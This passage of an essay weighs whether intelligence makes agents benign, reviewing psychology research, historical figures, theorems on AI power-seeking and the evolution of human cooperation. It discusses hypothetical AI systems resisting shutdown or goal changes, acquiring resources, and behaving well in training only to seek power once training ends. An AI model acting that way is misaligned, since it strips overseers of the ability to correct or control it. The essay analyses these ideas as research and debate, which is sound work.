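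*Toward a Theory of Individual Differences and Leadership* (Chan and Drasgow, 2001) found that cognitive ability had almost nothing to do with the motivation to lead among military recruits and students in Singapore and students in the United States. Data from the Nordic armies provide weak evidence of a positive link. Swedish psychologists gave higher marks to conscripts who were willing to take responsibility, and these marks correlated at 0.34 with the ability test. But the psychologists saw each conscript's test result before interviewing him, which may have influenced their marks. The Finnish army avoided that problem by using a questionnaire of 218 yes-or-no questions, with leadership motivation as one of eight scores. Terviö reports that the combined result correlated at 0.41 with ability. But he combined the scores to best predict earnings, so the correlation may be due more to self-confidence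 or diligence than to any wish to lead.

Agreeableness is a broad personality trait that covers warmth, trust and consideration for others. If intelligent people were gentler, agreeableness should rise with intelligence. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) pooled data on 162,636 people and found that, among the broad traits, intelligence correlated most strongly with openness to ideas and experience (0.20) and a tendency to anxiety and low mood (−0.09). Any correlation with agreeableness was weaker than both.

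Psychologists call three unpleasant traits the "dark triad": Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism, and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested two plausible hypotheses against 48 samples and found no consistent support for either. One was that clever people are more manipulative because they are better at getting away with it, and the other was that less able people turn to manipulation because they can't compete in other ways. A later meta-analysis of psychopathy alone, by Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), found a correlation with intelligence of −0.07.

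Most of these measures rely on people describing themselves, and an intelligent manipulator can recognize the purpose of a question about manipulation, which could make intelligent people look nicer than they are. Even taken at face value, the correlations are close to zero.

It's easy to overestimate what a weak correlation implies about exceptional people. Suppose that ability and acquisitiveness correlated at −0.1, which would be somewhat stronger than the link with psychopathy, and that both followed the usual bell curve. Take a woman who is 3 standard deviations above average in ability, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. Her expected acquisitiveness is the correlation multiplied by her ability score:

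−0.1 × 3 = −0.3

So the best guess is that she is 0.3 standard deviations less acquisitive than average. But people as able as she is vary in acquisitiveness almost as much as the whole population does, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995, compared with 1. She therefore has about a 38% chance of being more acquisitive than average, compared with 50% for a person of average ability.

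By the same calculation, about 23 in every 1,000 people of average ability would be more than 2 standard deviations above average in acquisitiveness, compared with about 10 in 1,000 people as able as this woman. That is a real reduction, but a country worried about extremely acquisitive people would still have reason to worry about its most able citizens. Her chance of being more acquisitive than average would fall to about 4% only if the correlation reached −0.5, and research on related traits has found no correlation close to that strong. These estimates also assume that the trend stays linear among very able people, which is even less certain for minds beyond the human range.

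### Violence

The evidence that intelligent people are peaceful is better. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) linked 700,514 Swedish men's scores on the army's intelligence test to their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. Men with higher scores had fewer convictions, and adjusting for their parents' social position barely changed the association.

Intelligent men might have fewer convictions because they come from calmer homes, so the researchers also compared brothers. The link between intelligence and convictions was about half as strong between full brothers as in the general population (−0.10 compared with −0.19 in their statistical model). Something brothers share, such as genes or upbringing, therefore seems to explain part of the link. The rest may arise because less intelligent boys tend to do worse at school, which leaves them with fewer prospects and so less to lose from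 a conviction.

Courts also don't convict everyone who is violent, and an intelligent offender may be harder to catch. A bigger problem is that much of the violence that ends in court is reactive aggression, a heated response to threat or frustration, like a punch outside a bar. Proactive aggression is planned and serves a purpose. Conviction records don't separate the two, and they leave out most of the people who have done the greatest harm by planning, because a minister who orders a massacre rarely appears before an ordinary criminal court. The Swedish figures are therefore good evidence that more intelligent men get into fewer fights, but poor evidence about how those men would act if they commanded an army.

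### Cooperation

Economists study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a selfish player does best by defecting, whatever the other does.

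Repeating the game changes this. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects in every later round. If each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, the game lasts four rounds on average. A player who always cooperates can expect $12, while one who always defects can expect $5 from the first round and about $3 from the rest, or $8 in total. If the chance of another round is only 25%, cooperating is worth $4 and defecting about $5.33. A player who cares only about money should therefore cooperate in the long game and defect in the short one.

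Garett Jones, the economist whose work on national IQ Patel used, gathered experiments with repeated versions of this game at American universities between 1959 and 2003. In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), he found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an entrance exam that correlates well with IQ. Jones compared whole universities, which also differ in wealth and in how well the students know each other.

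In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students a reasoning test, then had the higher scorers play games only with each other and the lower scorers do the same. Both groups cooperated about equally often at the start. Over many games, the higher scorers came to cooperate almost all the time, while the lower scorers cooperated less.

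The cleverer students seem to have cooperated more because they were better at seeing that betrayal would cost them money later, not because they were kinder. For an earlier paper from the same project (2014), the experimenters made each game likely to end sooner, so that cooperating paid less, and the difference between the groups vanished. For the 2019 paper, the experimenters also sorted students by agreeableness. Agreeable groups cooperated more, but only for a while, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted.

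A game in which generosity can't benefit the giver is a purer test of concern for others. *In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2014) reports on 446 residents of Tokyo suburbs who played several games that involved dividing money with a stranger. Thirty-one of them kept everything every time. These people had high IQs and tended to think before they acted. Another 39 were nearly as selfish but seemed to act on impulse, and the researchers considered them a different type.

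Thirty-one people are too few to support a general rule. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger survey, of 80,000 people in 76 countries, with more favourable results. People who rated their own mathematical ability highly were on average more altruistic and more trusting, and also more willing to punish unfair treatment. But people who overrate their mathematical ability may also overrate their altruism.

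Together, the games suggest that intelligence reliably helps people cooperate when cooperation benefits them. It is much less clear whether intelligence also makes them care more about others. The difference matters for LeCun's argument because a person who cooperates only for long-run gain has no reason to cooperate when there is nothing to gain.

### Famous examples on both sides

People who doubt that genius is peaceful often cite John von Neumann, who helped found game theory, the branch of mathematics behind these experiments. Colleagues who had also met Einstein sometimes said von Neumann had the quicker mind. Early in the Cold War, he reportedly wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union immediately, before it could build up a nuclear arsenal.

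The famous version of this remark comes from a February 1957 article in Life magazine, published just after his death, so it is someone's recollection and the wording may not be his. His general outlook is better documented. At a Senate hearing in 1955, he described himself as violently anti-communist and much more militaristic than most people. As a teenager he had lived through a short-lived communist government in Hungary, which probably shaped his views more than his gift for mathematics did.

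Norbert Wiener, another mathematical prodigy, drew the opposite conclusion about the same weapons. When a missile engineer asked him for a copy of a wartime paper, he refused in an open letter published in 1947 and said he would no longer publish work that might help militarists. Bertrand Russell changed sides. The British government jailed him in 1918 for writing against the First World War. In the late 1940s he argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons, and a decade later he led marches for nuclear disarmament. His intelligence can't explain all three positions, which changed with his estimate of the danger and of what a threat might achieve.

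Even Einstein, the usual example of a peaceful genius, gave up absolute pacifism in 1933 after Hitler came to power. He said that if he were Belgian, he would not refuse military service in the circumstances.

At the Nuremberg trials, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of the leading Nazi defendants a German version of a standard intelligence test. He published the results in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). The average score was 128. Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106. Hermann Göring scored 138, and the highest score, 143, went to Hjalmar Schacht, a former economics minister whom the court acquitted. The test compared the men with Americans rather than Germans, and its adjustment for age raised the scores of older defendants such as Schacht, who was 68. But errors of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion that an able group of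 men had helped to run a murderous government.

Governments of all kinds tend to promote able people, as the Swedish figures illustrate, so we should expect a dictatorship's senior officials to score high. These men's scores therefore don't show that intelligence makes people cruel. Gilbert concluded only that successful people in any field, including crime, are likely to be above average in intelligence. To learn whether ability made these men worse, he would have had to compare them with equally able Germans who refused to serve the regime or never had the chance.

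Göring's case shows that high intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, and Perelman's shows that it doesn't guarantee ambition. Examples can't show how common either kind of person is, because people remember the striking ones. Perelman became famous outside mathematics partly because he refused the Fields Medal in 2006. The other three winners that year accepted theirs, and few newspapers reported it. There are also no reliable IQ scores for Einstein, Perelman or von Neumann, since the figures in circulation are guesses based on their work.

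A fairer method is to choose people before anyone knows how they will turn out. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) traced 1,650 Americans who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13 in the 1970s. Four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies. Few people have such careers, so a good many of this group clearly didn't avoid powerful jobs. Most of the group held none of these positions, but we can't tell from job titles how many never wanted one and how many tried and failed.

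## Power as a means to other ends

People who don't want power for its own sake may still acquire a lot of it. A hospital manager, for example, might want control of the operating-theatre schedule only because she can't shorten the waiting lists without it, and a psychologist testing her for ambition might find nothing unusual. So even if researchers had shown that intelligent people care little for power, a very capable AI might still have reasons to acquire it.

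### Survival, resources and unchanged goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argued that some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

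The essayist Jason Crawford (2023) explains the standard cases with harmless-sounding goals such as calculating digits of π. A machine with that goal will produce no more digits if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It could work faster with more processors, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop its owners from changing its goal, because it would produce fewer digits of π if they set it to work on another number.

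The claim about protecting goals is more controversial than it looks. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and neglects the means to it, but an agent that gives up a goal no longer has a reason to pursue those means. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor makes no mistake by not applying to medical school. That seems right about the agent after the change. But before the change, the machine still wants digits of π, and if it chooses by comparing possible futures, it will prefer the one in which nobody alters its goal. So whether an AI will protect its goals depends on whether it makes decisions in that way.

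An AI could keep acquiring resources even if its task, unlike calculating π, has an end. Bostrom considered an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could inspect them for faults, then inspect them again in case it made a mistake the first time. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

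Crawford replies that nobody would pay for such a machine. A paperclip company wants a profit, so it would buy a system that weighs the value of another inspection against the cost. This is a reasonable forecast of what customers will ask for, but it doesn't show that developers can reliably build such a system.

The paperclip case also shows why the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the probability of success counts, the hundredth inspection promotes the goal of having 32 paperclips. But under that definition, it's nearly trivial that power promotes almost any goal, and we learn little about how hard an agent will try to get power.

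### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to settle mathematically whether the worry about AI seeking power comes only from imagining machines as human. They cited LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the suspicion that it does. They used Markov decision processes, the same kind of model Stuart Russell used for his coffee-fetching robot.

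A small example shows the main idea. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to room A, where it must stay forever. The right path leads to a hall, from which it can enter room B, C or D and stay there. Each room gives a reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent knows the rewards and heads for the best room. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so going right is the better choice in three quarters of draws.

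If room A stands for being switched off, the agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of reward draws, although it has no fear of death. With 99 rooms on the right instead of three, it would do so in 99% of draws.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from position s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being at s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each reward in the example is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a position that leads only to room A has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The hall has a power of 0.75, the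 average of the highest of three draws.

The theorem holds even if the rewards aren't independent. Suppose room A gives a reward of 9 and the others give 1, 2 and 3, so the agent goes left. There are 24 ways to distribute those four numbers among the four rooms. Only six put the 9 in room A, and in the other 18 the agent goes right. In general, if one choice offers a relabelled copy of everything another choice offers, and the agent can't reach either set of options by a different route, then at least as many of the redistributions favour the first choice as the second. That guarantee is weaker than the three quarters in the example.

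A larger example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player round a maze. Turner and colleagues keep the maze and the ghosts but vary the scoring rule. A player who is caught stays on one final screen, while a player who survives can continue in thousands of ways, so staying alive is the better choice under most scoring rules.

Even in these models, the more powerful position isn't always the better one. Suppose an agent can settle in one of three towns. One road leads to the first town and then on to the other two. A second road goes directly to the other two, but the agent can't get from them to the first. Taking the first road lets the agent choose among all three towns, but two times in three the best town is one of the other two, which the second road reaches sooner.

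The theorem assumes an agent that sees everything relevant in a world with finitely many states and always acts optimally, and real AI systems do neither. The theorem also counts every redistribution of rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose rewards that produce the behaviour they want. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

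### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They showed that it is enough for the agent to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An agent that thinks of a few plans at random and picks the best will often miss the ideal plan, but it will still tend to go right at the fork under most goals, because more of the outcomes it could be directed towards are on the right.

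This still counts possible goals regardless of which ones training would produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly addressed this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent had learned one of them. With some further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

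Training might leave this open. Suppose a robot learns to deliver parcels in a building where nobody ever tries to switch it off. "Deliver parcels" and "deliver parcels, but stop when asked" would earn it the same rewards, so training can't distinguish between the two goals. The difference will appear only when somebody first tries to switch the robot off. What it does then depends on which goal it learned, and we can't work that out by counting the possible goals. If training favours goals that people would find natural, the goal that includes stopping when asked may be much more likely.

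Developers could also include the switch in training and reward the robot for stopping. But a system that understood its situation might stop only because it expected a penalty for refusing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could then strengthen whatever unwanted goal had led the system to behave well, because good behavior would earn high rewards. Once the system noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. This argument is about what future systems might do, and it assumes that the system already has such a goal.

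Alexander Turner, who worked on both theorems, has become less confident about what they imply. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. He has since said that he is less pessimistic about the technical problem, and that the first paper mistakenly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get. In training, the software uses reward as a signal to adjust the system. The system may not come to seek reward itself, just as a child whose teacher praises neat handwriting may grow up to care about neatness, pleasing teachers, or neither.

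### Whether more power is always the better choice

The theorems also depend on particular models of an agent's surroundings. Tarsney wanted a more general test of whether agents pursue power by default. He imagines an agent that cares about something, but we know nothing else about its final goals. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and no pattern of preferences is impossible. The agent always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

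Tarsney defines having more power as being able to bring about a wider range of results, including a wider range of odds. If one position allows everything another does and more, this random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position also lets the agent improve on the other's odds in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Survival usually fits this pattern, since a living agent can get roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

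The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He points out that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it's obviously useful. Tarsney thinks his own results show a little more than that, but he accepts that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A politician who wins high office, for example, gains control of a budget but loses her privacy.

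Tarsney therefore tries comparing how wide a range of results each position allows, even when the results themselves differ. The bigger range is then no longer always the likelier choice. Suppose that one path gives a 1/2 chance of outcome X and a 1/3 chance of outcome Y. A second path lets the agent either swap those two chances or raise Y's further, to 2/3. The second path offers more options, but both make Y likelier than X, so the agent takes it only if it prefers Y to X, which is as likely as not. The bigger range is again the likelier choice if it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and extends beyond that copy in every direction.

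He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose a lottery will send an agent to one of four cities, each with an equal chance. The agent can remove one city, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each, or raise one city's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy in every city but one should remove that city, because this guarantees a good result, while raising another city's chance would give it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that would be happy in only one city should raise that city's chance to 1/2, because removing another city would raise it only to 1/3. Which ability gives the agent more power therefore depends on what it wants.

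The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goals, no other position would serve them better, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents pursue power by default, and that it is most informative about an agent with a good chance of getting near-absolute power. It may not be very informative about an agent among many others of similar strength, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things it values.

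Gallow finds that an agent with random desires has some biases, but they don't all favour power. It tends to preserve its desires and to choose acts that leave less to chance. In an online reply to readers of a draft, he explained that it also leans towards acts that give it more choices later, because more plans begin with those acts. But having more choices later makes the future less predictable, so the bias against chance counts against the same acts. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

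Gallow's method treats how much the agent likes one possible future as independent of how much it likes any other. Real desires are more orderly, in that someone who wants coffee will be pleased with almost every future in which she gets it and mostly indifferent to the details. An orderly goal could make power matter more than Gallow calculates if money or computers help in most of the futures the agent likes. It could make power matter less if the agent can easily get what it wants with what it has.

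Tarsney adds that an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. He gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer, which is the situation people fear with a badly designed AI.

### From useful to catastrophic

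Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents will probably pursue power.
3. They will probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad finds money useful and hopes his employer will pay him every month, so the first two claims are true of him. But he won't rob a bank, because his scruples limit how far he will go to get money. An argument that AI will be catastrophic depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

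In his view, the theorems don't fill the gap. They are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent that avoids shutdown may have no wish to control anyone. He also doubts that counting possible states can predict behaviour. If the single "off" state were replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, most reward functions would favour Dreamland by the theorem's own logic. In the example of the rooms, dividing room A into 100 identical cubicles would make the agent go left for about 97% of reward draws.

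If that prediction is right, developers can make AI safe by offering it sheep to count. If it's wrong, that's probably because any sensible agent would recognize that the cubicles are similar and value them alike. Thorstad prefers the second answer, but it also removes the original reason for expecting the agent to avoid being switched off.

He makes a similar point about values. When he meets an old lady at a crossing, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Of the 24 ways to reassign the values he places on these acts, 18 would make him a criminal. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so this doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one. He likewise expects the training of a capable AI to be imperfect but much better than random assignment.

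Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have some unintended goals. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, since its goals would differ from what people want, but it would hardly be a threat. The third claim requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to its other goals that they outweigh that harm. He doubts that language models will be like this, because they understand instructions and morality quite well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. Turner's dissertation contains a reply to this kind of evidence. An AI may know what people want without being motivated to do it, and a model's answer to a question is weak evidence about how it would act.

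In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so an AI with problematic objectives will by default have an incentive to get it. He doesn't claim that every AI will seek power, or that AIs will seek it because humans do. This version of the defenders' case is harder to refute by pointing to scruples. A defender can add Tarsney's result about absolute power. Thorstad's bank robber stands to gain some money, but a superintelligence might stand to gain everything its goals could ever require, so a scruple strong enough to resist the temptation to rob a bank might not be enough to resist the temptation to seize that much power.

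This is probably the defenders' best answer, but it isn't decisive. The harm grows along with the prize, and somebody who objects to robbing a bank should object far more to enslaving humanity. The agent's choice depends on which it thinks grows faster, and a theorem about random goals can't settle that. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar objection. They note that states seek power too, but a state needn't obliterate all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere.

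The third claim is also stronger than defenders need. Thorstad's version is about a wide range of agents, but a single sufficiently powerful agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe. His criticism shows that the usefulness of power doesn't by itself make catastrophe likely. To show that catastrophe is unlikely, he would need good evidence that training reliably gives AI systems, including the most capable ones, scruples like his.

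### Goals that do not demand everything

Both sides have mostly been discussing utility maximisers, agents that pick whichever option scores highest by a single standard. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether AI systems will be like that, but agrees that a utility maximiser would often want to control everything. Suppose one maximiser wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They could in principle settle on a universe of red cubes, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to take the other's.

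An agent can push towards a goal without being so thorough. Grace calls such agents pseudo-agents. A thermostat, at one extreme, keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by switching the heating on and off. A cleverer version might also open and close the windows. Only something close to a utility maximiser would also buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at the right temperature.

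She also imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as going north when it is in the hallway. It would usually leave the house tidy, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. Similarly, an AI that runs a supermarket chain might behave like a person trying to make the chain profitable. It would plan and negotiate, but it wouldn't try to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the behaviour it learned.

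Grace thinks businesses may prefer such systems. Employers often favour someone who predictably follows the rules over someone who advances the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. But businesses also have a reason to want systems that can work out for themselves how to reach a goal, since these save people the trouble of planning. Companies have built many more agents since she wrote, but this doesn't refute her, because an agent that carries out long tasks can still be far from a utility maximiser.

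Pseudo-agents aren't necessarily safe either. No physical system can do all the calculation that perfect maximising requires, so Grace counts humans as pseudo-agents at best, and humans have built many empires. The hospital manager didn't want to control everything, but her goal still gave her a reason to take over her colleagues' responsibilities one at a time. Grace's distinction undermines only the inference from "this system pursues a goal" to "this system will seize anything that might help".

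### What scholars need

Unworldly scholars are often pseudo-agents of a benign kind. They want to solve a problem and will make some effort to get the resources they need, but they don't consider every possible way of getting more. How much power they seek depends largely on the problem. A historian may need only free time and a library card, while a chemist needs a laboratory, and therefore grants and a say in whom the university hires.

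Particle physicists need some of the largest machines ever built. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American physicists lobbied for the Superconducting Super Collider, an underground ring in Texas 87 kilometres around. Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Probably few of these physicists entered the field because they enjoyed lobbying. They sought a great deal of public money because they needed it to answer their questions, and when Congress refused, they complained and found other work. Thorstad's first two claims are true of them, but the third plainly isn't.

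A scholar can also gain power over other people by getting what he needs for his work. The Danish king Frederick II suspected that the astronomer Tycho Brahe didn't want a royal castle because running it would interrupt his studies. In 1576 the king offered Tycho the island of Hven instead. Tycho may have had no particular wish to rule peasants, but he built the finest observatory in Europe there partly with the unpaid labour of the islanders, who complained about it.

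The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI version of the unworldly scholar. Its only task is to prove a mathematical conjecture, and it turns the whole planet into computers to improve its chances. As Turner says, it bears nobody any ill will. Perelman also wanted to prove a conjecture, but he stopped when he had a proof. A machine trying to maximize its probability of success would always have a use for another computer. Unless it cared about people, it would have no reason to avoid taking the computers they were using.

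## How human cooperation and caring evolved

Most mathematicians wouldn't take a neighbour's computer to finish a proof sooner, partly because they care at least a little about the neighbour. It isn't obvious how such concern could have evolved. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and an animal that gives away food or risks its life for others should end up with fewer.

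In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006) states the problem with two numbers, both measured in fitness, which is roughly success in leaving offspring. A cooperator gives up some fitness (the cost, c) so that someone else gains some (the benefit, b). A defector gives up nothing and provides no benefit.

Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4. In a population of 101 animals, 51 are cooperators, and each helps one other animal chosen at random. The average cooperator gains 2 from the other 50 cooperators and loses 1 by helping, for a net gain of 1. The average defector gains slightly more than 2 and loses nothing. Defectors therefore have more offspring, and their share of the population grows until no cooperators are left. Everyone then gains 0, although each would have gained 3 if all had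 cooperated.

Cooperation can survive if helpers tend to benefit other helpers or their own relatives, or if refusing to help leaves an individual worse off. Biologists have proposed several ways this could happen.

### Relatives

An animal's relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread by helping copies of itself. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, natural selection can favour helping a relative when

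r > c/b

Here r is relatedness, the probability that two animals share a particular gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, relatedness must exceed 1/4. Helping a brother is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2 to the helper's genes, which is more than the cost, but helping a cousin is worth only 1/2.

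If relatedness is zero, the benefit to the other animal does not help spread the helper's genes, however large that benefit is. Kin selection can therefore explain why parents make sacrifices for their children, but not why anyone makes them for a stranger.

Animals also can't inspect each other's genes, so they rely on cues to recognize relatives. A young bird in the nest is nearly always the parents' own, and parents feed whatever opens its beak there. Cuckoos exploit this by laying eggs in other birds' nests. The foster parents work hard to feed an unrelated chick because they respond to its begging rather than to relatedness itself.

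### Repeated favours and reputation

Unrelated animals can gain by taking turns to help each other. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed this mechanism, which biologists call direct reciprocity. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it works only if the same two animals are likely enough to meet again. If w is the chance of another meeting after each one, Nowak's condition is

w > c/b

The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which means helping at the first meeting and then copying what the other player did last time. With the same cost and benefit, two tit-for-tat players each gain 3 per meeting. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets 4 the first time and nothing afterwards.

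| Chance of meeting again | Average number of meetings | Total for a cooperator | Total for a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 1⅓ | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, helping leaves a player better off than defecting only if the chance of meeting again is above one quarter. If the chance is zero, the defector always comes out ahead by the amount the helper gives up, however large the benefit, because the helper and the defector both receive it. A lone cooperator among defectors would lose 1 at each first meeting and gain nothing. It is more likely to take over the population than it would be by luck alone only if the chance of meeting again is above one half.

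Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one player accidentally fails to help, the other retaliates, and the two can go on punishing each other for a long time. A more generous version sometimes helps even after a refusal, and with these numbers it would forgive three refusals in four. So selection can favour forgiveness as well as retaliation, but only between individuals who each have something to offer. An animal strong enough to take what it wants has less reason to trade favours.

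People also help others who can't return the favour, and Nowak thinks reputation explains much of this. Someone who sees me help a stranger may be more willing to help me later. The condition is the same as before, except that w becomes q, the chance of knowing another person's reputation. If the recipient gains four times what the helper loses, q must also exceed one quarter.

A reputation system needs a rule for judging people. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of such rules and found that a simple one did well. Under this rule, people gain a good reputation by helping those in good standing or refusing to help those in bad standing, and lose it by doing the opposite. In other simulations, Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found that direct reciprocity does better than reputation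 unless memory is limited or unreliable.

Keeping track of reputations takes a good memory and a lot of gossip. Nowak suggests that the advantage of doing this well helped drive the evolution of language and human intelligence. If so, cooperation may be partly a cause of human intelligence rather than a result of it. But people improve their reputations only through good deeds that others hear about, so reputation by itself would favour someone who was generous in public and selfish in private.

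### Choosing partners and sharing childcare

People can also refuse to deal with anyone selfish. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that about 400,000 years ago, our ancestors could no longer find enough food alone and had to forage together. Those who shared unfairly or lost their tempers could not find partners and went hungry. Women may also have preferred gentler men who would help raise their children. Under these conditions, selection would favour being a good partner, and perhaps feeling real sympathy for the other person.

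The primatologist Richard Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, points out a gap in this account. A strong, violent man whom nobody chose could take the food others had gathered, as male lions take meat from females' kills. He could also force women to have sex. Male chimpanzees and some male baboons regularly coerce females who resist. So choosing partners works only if the people who choose can enforce their refusal.

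Shared childcare might also have made people gentler. In some species, adults help raise young that aren't their own. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy is the best-known supporter of the view that early humans did this too. A mother with several helpers can raise more children than she could alone. Shared childcare would have favoured adults who were patient with children and children who were good at winning over adults.

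Wrangham doubts that shared childcare explains the decline in male aggression. Supporters of the idea date it to nearly two million years ago, whereas he thinks the decline happened mainly in our own species, within roughly the last 300,000 years. Males also aren't gentle in every species that raises its young cooperatively. Male tamarins, small South American monkeys, get along well with each other, but wolves have a clear hierarchy and the males often fight. Shared childcare may therefore help explain tenderness towards children without explaining why adult men tolerate each other.

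### Coalitions against bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm believed that our ancestors dealt with bullies by joining forces. In most monkeys and apes that live in groups with several males, one male reaches the top by beating the others one at a time, and gets more than his share of food and mates. When a man tries this among nomadic hunter-gatherers, the rest of the group unites against him. They begin with ridicule and reprimands. If he carries on, they shun him, and as a last resort they kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker majority together control the would-be bully.

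*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) describes two ways such killings could have changed human nature. The first is that killing violent men would have left them with fewer children. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes a similar observation by Darwin, that "violent and quarrelsome men often come to a bloody end".

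The second is by making selfishness dangerous for everybody. Men who could safely kill the strongest member of their group could kill anyone else in it, including people with a reputation for stealing or refusing to share. Following the rules became safer, so people who felt guilty about cheating or cared about fairness were less likely to get into trouble. Wrangham compares such feelings to a tax that people impose on themselves to avoid a much larger penalty.

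Any theory of punishment has to account for the risk to the punisher. If I confront a bully alone, I may get hurt, while everybody who stayed out of it benefits just as much. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* notes that people in small societies rarely seem to take this risk alone. They reduce it by acting together, which fits Boehm's account.

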